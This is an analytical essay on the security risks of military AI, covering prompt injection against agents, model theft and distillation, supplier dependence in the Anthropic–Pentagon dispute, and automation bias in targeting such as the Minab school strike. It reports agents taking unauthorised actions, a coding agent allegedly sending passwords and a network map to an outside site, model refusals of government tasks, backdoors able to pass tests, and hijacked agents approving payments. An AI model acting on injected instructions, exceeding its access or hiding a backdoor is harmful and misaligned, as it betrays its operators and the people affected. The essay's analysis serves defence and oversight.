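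In January 2025, researchers at the AI Safety Institute of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported tests of attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while the strongest new attack they developed for this model succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The model is now old, but the gap is a reason to distrust any safety score based on attacks the developer already knew about.

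The damage depends on what the system can do. If a model that only summarises email reads a malicious message, the worst result is a misleading summary. An agent that can also open files and send messages might forward classified documents to the attacker. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow.

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the NSA and other cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In one scenario in the guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's powers, and starts changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action, and other agents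 accept its output without checking it.

The agencies recommend that organisations never give AI agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Few military tasks meet that description, yet the agencies acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure.

To limit the damage, David C endorses a rule that when a model processes information from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. But this rules out much of what makes agents attractive to a security service. For example, an agent that reads captured enemy documents could not also redirect a surveillance drone based on what it found. A person could approve each step, but the agent would then lose the speed that justified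 using it.

Nobody has yet found a dependable way for an agent to read hostile material and act on it with real authority. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Even without an attacker, agents sometimes take unauthorised actions.

Attackers may have to reword a prompt injection for each model, but all the main suppliers' language models share the underlying weakness, so buying from several suppliers gives little protection. Nguyen notes that OpenAI, too, called the problem unsolved after launching an AI browser in October 2025.

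### Theft and distillation

A trained model is a large file of parameters, which an attacker could steal by breaking into the developer's network or bribing an employee. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 such methods. A thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions and search it for weaknesses in private. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. If a military uses one of these models without modifying it, an adversary can practise attacks on an exact copy.

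Distillation is a cheaper way to copy a model. Someone asks one model (the "teacher") many questions and trains another (the "student") on the answers. This requires only an account with the supplier, or many accounts if the supplier limits how much each can be used. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

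*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that distillation threatens the US military because its most advanced systems rely on commercial frontier models. Adversaries can copy much of what the public versions of these models do without breaking into the Pentagon. The original models keep working, but the United States loses some of its lead, and its rivals learn how the models tend to behave.

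A student model can also help an adversary prepare other attacks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked a commercial service that classified images of handwritten digits. They trained a substitute model on the service's answers and altered images until the substitute misclassified them. The service then misclassified 84 per cent of those images. A rival could test deceptive documents on a student model before using them against the real system, where repeated failures might raise an alarm.

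It is less clear how well this would work against a military's language model. A student model imitates only the behaviour that its makers sampled, and the military version may have different fine-tuning, instructions and data. The student also goes out of date whenever the supplier changes the original. Elbaum says distillation is a major reason the gap between American and Chinese models is narrowing, but Chinese laboratories' own research could equally explain it. He proposes that the Pentagon have exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before their public release. That would delay copying, but fewer outsiders would have looked for a model's faults before the military started using it.

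### How AI helps defenders

Supporters of rapid adoption can argue that AI also removes weaknesses. Many attacks on networks exploit flaws in ordinary software, and AI models now find these flaws in large numbers. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the finalists' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. They repaired 43 of them, averaging 45 minutes per task.

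Anthropic described a much larger effort in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and software maintainers, so that they could make repairs first. Outsiders could verify little of the company's total at the time, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic kept the details secret.

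The UK AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show how the model would perform against an alert security team. It is still good evidence that the model can exploit flaws as well as find them.

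An AI system that helps defenders find weaknesses may also help attackers exploit them faster, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. In June, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was worried about companies releasing "cyber weapons" such as Mythos. The NSA kept using the model despite the Pentagon's ban on its maker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported in May that attackers already use AI to survey targets, develop tools and analyse stolen data.

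### The speed of patching

After a flaw is found, the developer has to write and test a correction (a patch), and each organisation that uses the software remains vulnerable until it installs the patch. Attackers can study a published patch to work out which flaw it corrects, then attack organisations that have not installed it yet.

AI can therefore speed up both sides and still leave defenders worse off, so discovering flaws faster is not enough to protect them. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers need 20 days to exploit a newly discovered flaw, while defenders need 10 days to write a patch and another 20 to install it everywhere. The last machines are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts both the attackers' work and the writing of the patch to one day, but installation still takes 20, the exposure rises to 20 days.

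Defenders were often too slow even before Mythos. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that in 2023 attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw after its patch came out, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of flaws in the equipment that connects their networks to the internet, and took a median of 32 days to do so. The two reports cover different sets of flaws, so the comparison is rough.

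Armed forces may find it harder than most organisations to catch up on patching, because they can't always take a ship's or an aircraft's computers out of service, and some of their equipment is so old that nobody still writes patches for it. Installing patches faster is also risky, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. Testing an update on a few machines first reduces that risk but leaves the rest exposed in the meantime.

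Defenders have some advantages. They can examine source code that attackers may not have, a single patch can protect every user who installs it, and they can get a new model before attackers do if its developer holds back the public release, as Anthropic did. Governments can also help coordinate repairs. Stassis reports that a White House executive order in June set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the AI industry. According to figures Nguyen cites, organisations that use AI extensively detect and contain intrusions 98 days faster than those that don't, although such organisations may simply have better security teams.

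If defenders find and patch flaws faster than programmers create them, old software should gradually become safer. But programmers now also use AI to write new code, and Nguyen cites an analysis by Veracode, a software security company, which found exploitable flaws in nearly 45 per cent of AI-generated code. He adds that many organisations hesitate to let defensive AI act on its own because an attacker might turn it against them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave a similar warning in July, while encouraging organisations to use AI for cyber defence.

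Patching is also much less effective against weaknesses in the models themselves. A developer can correct a faulty line of code in an operating system, but no comparable fix stops a language model from treating data as instructions. A state might use AI to secure its networks against conventional attacks and still be vulnerable through the AI agents that have access to those networks.

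## Dependence on AI suppliers

Supplier dependence means relying on an outside firm or country for an AI service that it can withdraw, restrict, alter or lose. Unlike an attacker, the company that supplies an AI system does not have to find a way into it, because it trained the model and often runs it too.

### How a supplier can fail a state

A supplier can prohibit certain uses of its AI in the contract or train the model to decline certain requests. When a model declines a request, work stops immediately. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service.

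A supplier can also change a model without telling the customer. If staff use the model over a network, the supplier can replace it overnight, and the new version may give worse answers to instructions that worked on the old one. A copy on the customer's own machines stays the same until someone replaces it.

States can lose access to an AI service because of a technical outage, a bankruptcy, a war or a dispute. A third party can also compromise the supplier, its cloud host or a contractor. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* relays an October 2026 WIRED investigation into one possible case. A contractor reportedly connected a personal AI coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network that several intelligence agencies used. The agent ran there for about two months with administrative access and appears to have sent passwords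 and a map of the network to an outside website. The website had a known flaw that could let attackers steal credentials, though there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it. Accenture says an independent investigation found that the allegations had no merit.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute between a state and an AI supplier began over a refusal and ended in a loss of service. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out its early history, most of which neither side contested.

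US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work with those limits in place.

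In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael at the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Around this time, an Anthropic executive alarmed Michael by asking a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told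 the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

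Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said military contractors could do no business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes it as the first for an American company. The Pentagon memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

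Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems was slow and costly. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that the head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting made by the US company Palantir, used prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. The military meanwhile kept using Claude in the war on Iran. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models.

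The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin temporarily blocked one designation that month. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the country was at war.

That same month, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, and the NSA kept using it. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, the removal of Anthropic's products sped up. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove them by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's own deadline, according to a memo reported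 by Breaking Defense and relayed by the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026).

The two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. A spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

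Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December 2026, so the designation stood. On 20 November, Michael was asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He said it did not for "war activities" or supply-chain work, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than the spokesperson's statement and leaves open whether the NSA still uses Mythos.

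### Whether the supplier's limits are themselves a vulnerability

The government's case does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, by the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side, argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Such a vendor leaves commanders unsure whether its technology will work. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

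Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception to its limits. If so, a private firm might have had to decide on a military request during an operation. Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere with a deployed model, and argued instead that the company might sabotage the next version. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited tasks that the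 model had refused, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

This argument is too broad, because any company that trains a model could plant something in the next version, even after signing an "any lawful use" clause. The government can answer that it has less reason to worry about firms that accept its terms, but that is a judgement about trust. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

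Anthropic's two limits also have different justifications. The limit on autonomous warfare is mainly about reliability. A developer may know more than its customer about how its model fails, but the case for this limit should weaken as models improve. The limit on surveillance depends more on a view of what the law should forbid, which elected officials can fairly say is for them to decide. Both limits were weak protection against misuse because Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was following them.

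The limits were still a safeguard, and the Pentagon removed them to address its dependence on Anthropic. Whether that leaves the public less protected depends on what rules the government puts in their place. Michael has also come to describe the limits more broadly. In November he said that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, but the court record describes only the two restrictions as still in dispute.

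### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that observers largely see the contract rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

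The clause is about what a company is able to do, and a company can still switch off a model that runs on its servers even if a contract forbids it. To meet the clause in full, an agency would need its own copy of the model's parameters, on machines the supplier cannot access, and a licence to keep using them after the contract ends. It would also need the software that runs the model and staff who can maintain it.

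Claude Gov came close to this arrangement, since Anthropic could not access the deployed model. But the Pentagon obtained it through partner companies' platforms, and a firm that operates the data centre can cut off the model as effectively as the firm that trained it. To secure its access, an agency would have to control the model file and either run the data centre itself or be able to move the model to another one quickly.

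Preventing unauthorised changes to an installed model is easier. An agency can compute the model file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one parameter, and check it before each use. It can also refuse any update it has not approved and keep the old version in case the new one performs badly. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the agency tested, but that file may still have been unsafe.

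New versions of a model are the hardest supplier risk to manage. Anthropic told the court that Claude cannot be patched like ordinary software, so each new model replaces the old one completely. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before approving it. These tests can catch a drop in quality or new refusals, but a model with a backdoor may pass them. To reduce that risk, the government would have to supervise the training and check the data, or train the model itself. Even then, it could not rule out a backdoor, because no known method finds every one.

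If a model refuses a lawful government order because of how its developer trained it, the developer has arguably prevented the government from using it. The government could ask for the right to retrain the model, but removing unwanted refusals may also remove caution that the operators want to keep.

No system can literally meet the clause with respect to adversaries, because an enemy can feed a model deceptive data, jam its communications or bomb the building it runs in. The clause makes more sense as a direction to reduce these risks than as a standard an agency could certify it has met.

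It also conflicts with another aim of the memorandum, to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". The safest model under the supplier clause is one the government has held and tested for a long time, but such a model will no longer be among the most advanced.

### From one supplier to eight

In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one AI supplier to eight on its most highly classified networks. A refusal by one supplier is now much less serious, because an agency that runs into one company's limits can turn to another. Having more suppliers also weakens the bargaining position of any company that wants limits. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns.

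The eight suppliers provide different things, so one cannot always replace another. They include model developers such as OpenAI and Google, the chip designer Nvidia, and Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, which are there largely for their computing services. Some of the eight may therefore depend on others in the group for the data centres their models run in.

The companies also depend on the same suppliers. Most large models run on Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon design alternatives, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including theirs. The companies' training data overlaps too. In the beta-factor model, adding more suppliers does not reduce the risk of failures from such shared causes.

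Using more suppliers also makes compromise by a third party more likely. Each company has its own employees, contractors and update process, and an attacker needs to compromise only one company to reach some part of the network. Having several suppliers is still safer than having one if the main worry is losing the service altogether, but the advantage is less clear if the main worry is espionage.

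### Foreign suppliers and physical sites

The United States dealt with Anthropic from a strong position because the company was American and subject to American law, and its main competitors were in the same country. Most states have no frontier developer of their own, so they have to consider the supplier's government as well as the supplier.

A foreign company can withdraw services even from a close partner of its home government. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to the newspaper, the intelligence unit had moved the recordings elsewhere before the cutoff, which limited the damage to its work.

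A government can cut off another country's access to a company's service even when the company has no dispute with that country. In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images for several days during a disagreement over peace talks. The service was not an AI model, but a country that reaches an American or Chinese model over the internet could lose access in the same way.

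A state can protect itself against the sudden withdrawal of a foreign cloud service, which would stop work the same day, by running a foreign model on its own machines. It then depends on foreign chips, but a halt in chip deliveries takes effect more slowly. Existing data centres keep running, and the shortage grows as equipment wears out and rivals install newer models that need more computing power.

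Data centres can also fail physically. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre took more than 600 public systems offline and destroyed a store of civil servants' work files that had no outside backup. National ownership did not protect the government from the risk of keeping so many systems and files in one building.

In wartime, data centres can also be attacked deliberately. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. Banks and payment companies were among the customers that reported disruption. The strikes are better evidence that commercial cloud sites can become targets than that any particular government function was harmed.

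Foreign suppliers can reduce this physical risk. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let ministries move their data to cloud servers abroad, and Amazon and Microsoft helped them do it. Russian missiles soon struck a government data centre, but Ukraine already had copies of important records in other countries. It had accepted greater dependence on American companies because its own buildings were within missile range.

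## Human control over AI-supported decisions

A state can have secure access to an AI system and still lack control over the decisions it makes with that system. Governments usually respond to this concern by promising that a person will decide. But even if they always keep that promise, the person may contribute less and less to the decisions.

### Four conditions of control

To control an AI system, the people responsible for it need information, time, competence and authority. They have to see the evidence for and against a recommendation, and have enough time to examine it before the action becomes irreversible. They need the skill to judge that evidence, and they have to know what the software checks and what it leaves to them. They also need to be able to refuse a recommendation without wrecking the operation or their careers.

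Strength in one condition for human control does not make up for the lack of another. A general with an hour to decide, long experience and full authority to refuse will still approve a bad strike if the file is wrong and nothing in it indicates the error.

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, requires less. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and "take corrective action as needed". Monitoring provides some of the information needed for control, and corrective action implies some authority. But the definition sets no time limit, so staff who discover a mistaken strike the next morning and correct the database have arguably met it. Correcting an error afterward may be enough for a supply order, which someone can cancel, but not for a missile strike, which can't be undone.

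Other parts of the memorandum partly fill this gap by requiring a training curriculum that covers the limitations of AI and by making commanders accountable for following the memorandum's rules on surveillance, bias and civil liberties. This accountability establishes who is responsible for a bad decision but doesn't give commanders the means to prevent one.

### In the loop, on the loop, and approval in name only

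A system with a human "in the loop" acts only after a person approves. A system with a human "on the loop" acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so a weapon of this kind fires unless the person stops it. NDTV reported in June that revised US targeting doctrine foresees a shift towards AI that initiates actions under human monitoring, while the directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

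A person can be "in the loop" on a decision without reviewing it closely. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, people approved the strikes but hardly reviewed them.

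A very high approval rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking the AI's recommendations, or that the recommendations are good. Planting known mistakes among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers reject is a better test of whether they are still checking. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags.

### How control erodes while a person still signs

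A hypothetical targeting cell has ten analysts who each work eight hours a day. If they handle 40 possible targets a day, each target gets two hours of an analyst's time. The analyst can call up recent imagery, search other databases and phone a colleague who knows the district. Then the cell gets software that assembles the file on each target. Headquarters sees how quickly the files now appear and asks for 400 a day. Analysts then have 12 minutes for each target, which is enough time to read the file but rarely enough to check it against anything else.

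The software also shifts the analyst's task from working out what a building in a photograph is to deciding whether there is any reason to reject a ranked target that already has a weapon and a unit matched to it. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes such recommendations from Palantir's Maven platform, which identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and then generated courses of action that included the direction of attack and the munitions. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) warn in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates can make operators too deferential.

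After a few years, some of the analysts have never built a file from raw sources and the rest are out of practice. This makes them worse at spotting the software's mistakes, so they have more reason to defer to it, and they practise even less.

By then it is also harder to refuse. Other units have planned their movements around the list, so rejecting one target disrupts the schedule. Rejecting the software would take the cell back to 40 targets a day in a campaign planned for 400. The analysts still sign every file, and the written procedure has not changed.

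No one in this example decided to give up control. A commander could have prevented most of the damage by using the software to examine the same 40 targets more thoroughly. The pressure to ask for 400 targets instead comes partly from the need to keep up with the enemy.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. In an early experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some of the students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, about two thirds of its users followed it, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted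 it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested automation bias in a military scenario with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

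The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so these effects may differ in size for trained officers. The pattern is still a concern for a military that gives AI tools to more than a million people, because a short course may lead many of them to trust the tools without teaching them enough to question the results.

Expertise offers only partial protection against wrong AI advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent.

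People make similar mistakes with language models. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, but the doctors who received the planted errors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others. Both groups received advice from the model, so the trial does not show whether doctors do better without any.

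Researchers have also measured the loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28 per cent in the three months before AI was introduced to 22 per cent in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may have contributed to the fall.

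When people rely on automation, some of their skills last longer than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that the pilots' handling of the controls had held up well despite years of automated flying. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Reviewing a machine's recommendation is more like these tasks than like handling the controls.

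### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army faced automation bias long before it used language models. Its Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire with very little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base. Its computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Much of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of air traffic. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad for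 Iraq, and that the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, a step short of firing. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

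Both crews had the authority to hold fire, but the one that fired on the Tornado lacked information and time, and the other did not understand what its system would do next. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootings, blamed training that taught crews drills rather than judgement and left them too trusting of the automation.

The Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the campaign, and hesitating over a real one could have killed many more people than the two mistakes did. But by Hawley's count, two of the system's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

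### The pace of Operation Epic Fury

Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli strikes. According to Kane and Chaudhry, who cite the *Washington Post*, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Other accounts give similar figures for different events. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, citing a Bloomberg News investigation, reports that staff re-assessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in the days before the offensive.

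These may be largely the same targets at different stages. Only the first version makes AI the source of the targets, which is hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's statement that specialists develop target lists independently of AI. According to Bloomberg, possible targets went into Maven from an existing military database, and Maven helped turn them into recommendations. If so, both descriptions could be partly right, since people had compiled the database and software helped choose from it.

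Critics of the campaign can use the first version to calculate how much time reviewers would have for each target. One reviewer checking 1,000 targets one at a time over 24 hours, without a break, would have about 86 seconds per target. Ten reviewers dividing the targets among themselves would have about 14 minutes per target. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven which says that the program has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day. At that rate, one reviewer would have about 17 seconds per target, and ten would have just under three minutes.

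This arithmetic cannot show how long anyone spent on a target. It assumes that the review took place during those 24 hours, but according to the Bloomberg account, much of it happened earlier. If ten people had worked 12 hours a day for the four days before the attack, each target would have had 29 minutes. The number of reviewers is not public, and some targets may have taken hours and others seconds. An average also leaves out what the reviewers looked at. A reviewer could have spotted a school in a minute or two on a recent satellite image, but might have missed it after an hour with an old file.

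The first day probably had the most strikes. Kane and Chaudhry give a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

The evidence that staff were short of time is stronger than the arithmetic. According to Berliner Zeitung, Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and staff had to finish in days work that used to take weeks or months. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Both accounts can be true, because authority is only one of the four conditions.

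### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The United States at first denied responsibility. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible.

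The Pentagon has not published its investigation. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials considered the investigation nearly complete and planned to withhold it until after the elections, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. Public knowledge of its findings therefore comes mainly from people who spoke to Bloomberg, most of them anonymously.

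NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that the school stood on land that had belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. According to the report, US intelligence analysts recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility when staff fed its entries into Maven, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day of strikes.

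About three dozen people took part in the steps between the first intelligence and the launch. Lawyers examined whether the target was lawful, and specialists estimated the harm to civilians. The commander confirmed, as required, that there was enough intelligence and that his forces had taken adequate precautions. But not all of these people checked for themselves what the building was. This is a common-cause failure in a human organisation, since adding reviewers gives little protection if they all rely on the same database entry.

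Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence and flag reasons against a target.

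Another safeguard was missing because no specialist from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the school. Such a review was customary rather than mandatory, and Bloomberg leaves open whether it would have prevented the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme behind the teams, which had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The administration ended the programme in 2025.

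In March, Gizmodo relayed a *New York Times* report that officials thought AI an "unlikely" cause of the strike and suspected human error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) drew the same conclusion, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. By September, the people involved in the Pentagon's investigation were listing over-reliance on AI among several causes. These accounts are compatible because people left an error in the record, and some of them then trusted software to catch it, though its maker says the software was not responsible for catching errors of that kind.

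The reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself, or that the school would have been spared without Maven. The false classification had already gone uncorrected for years when nobody was under time pressure. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplified existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercised judgement. That fits what staff reportedly expected of Maven, but unless the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of the deadline and the staff cuts.

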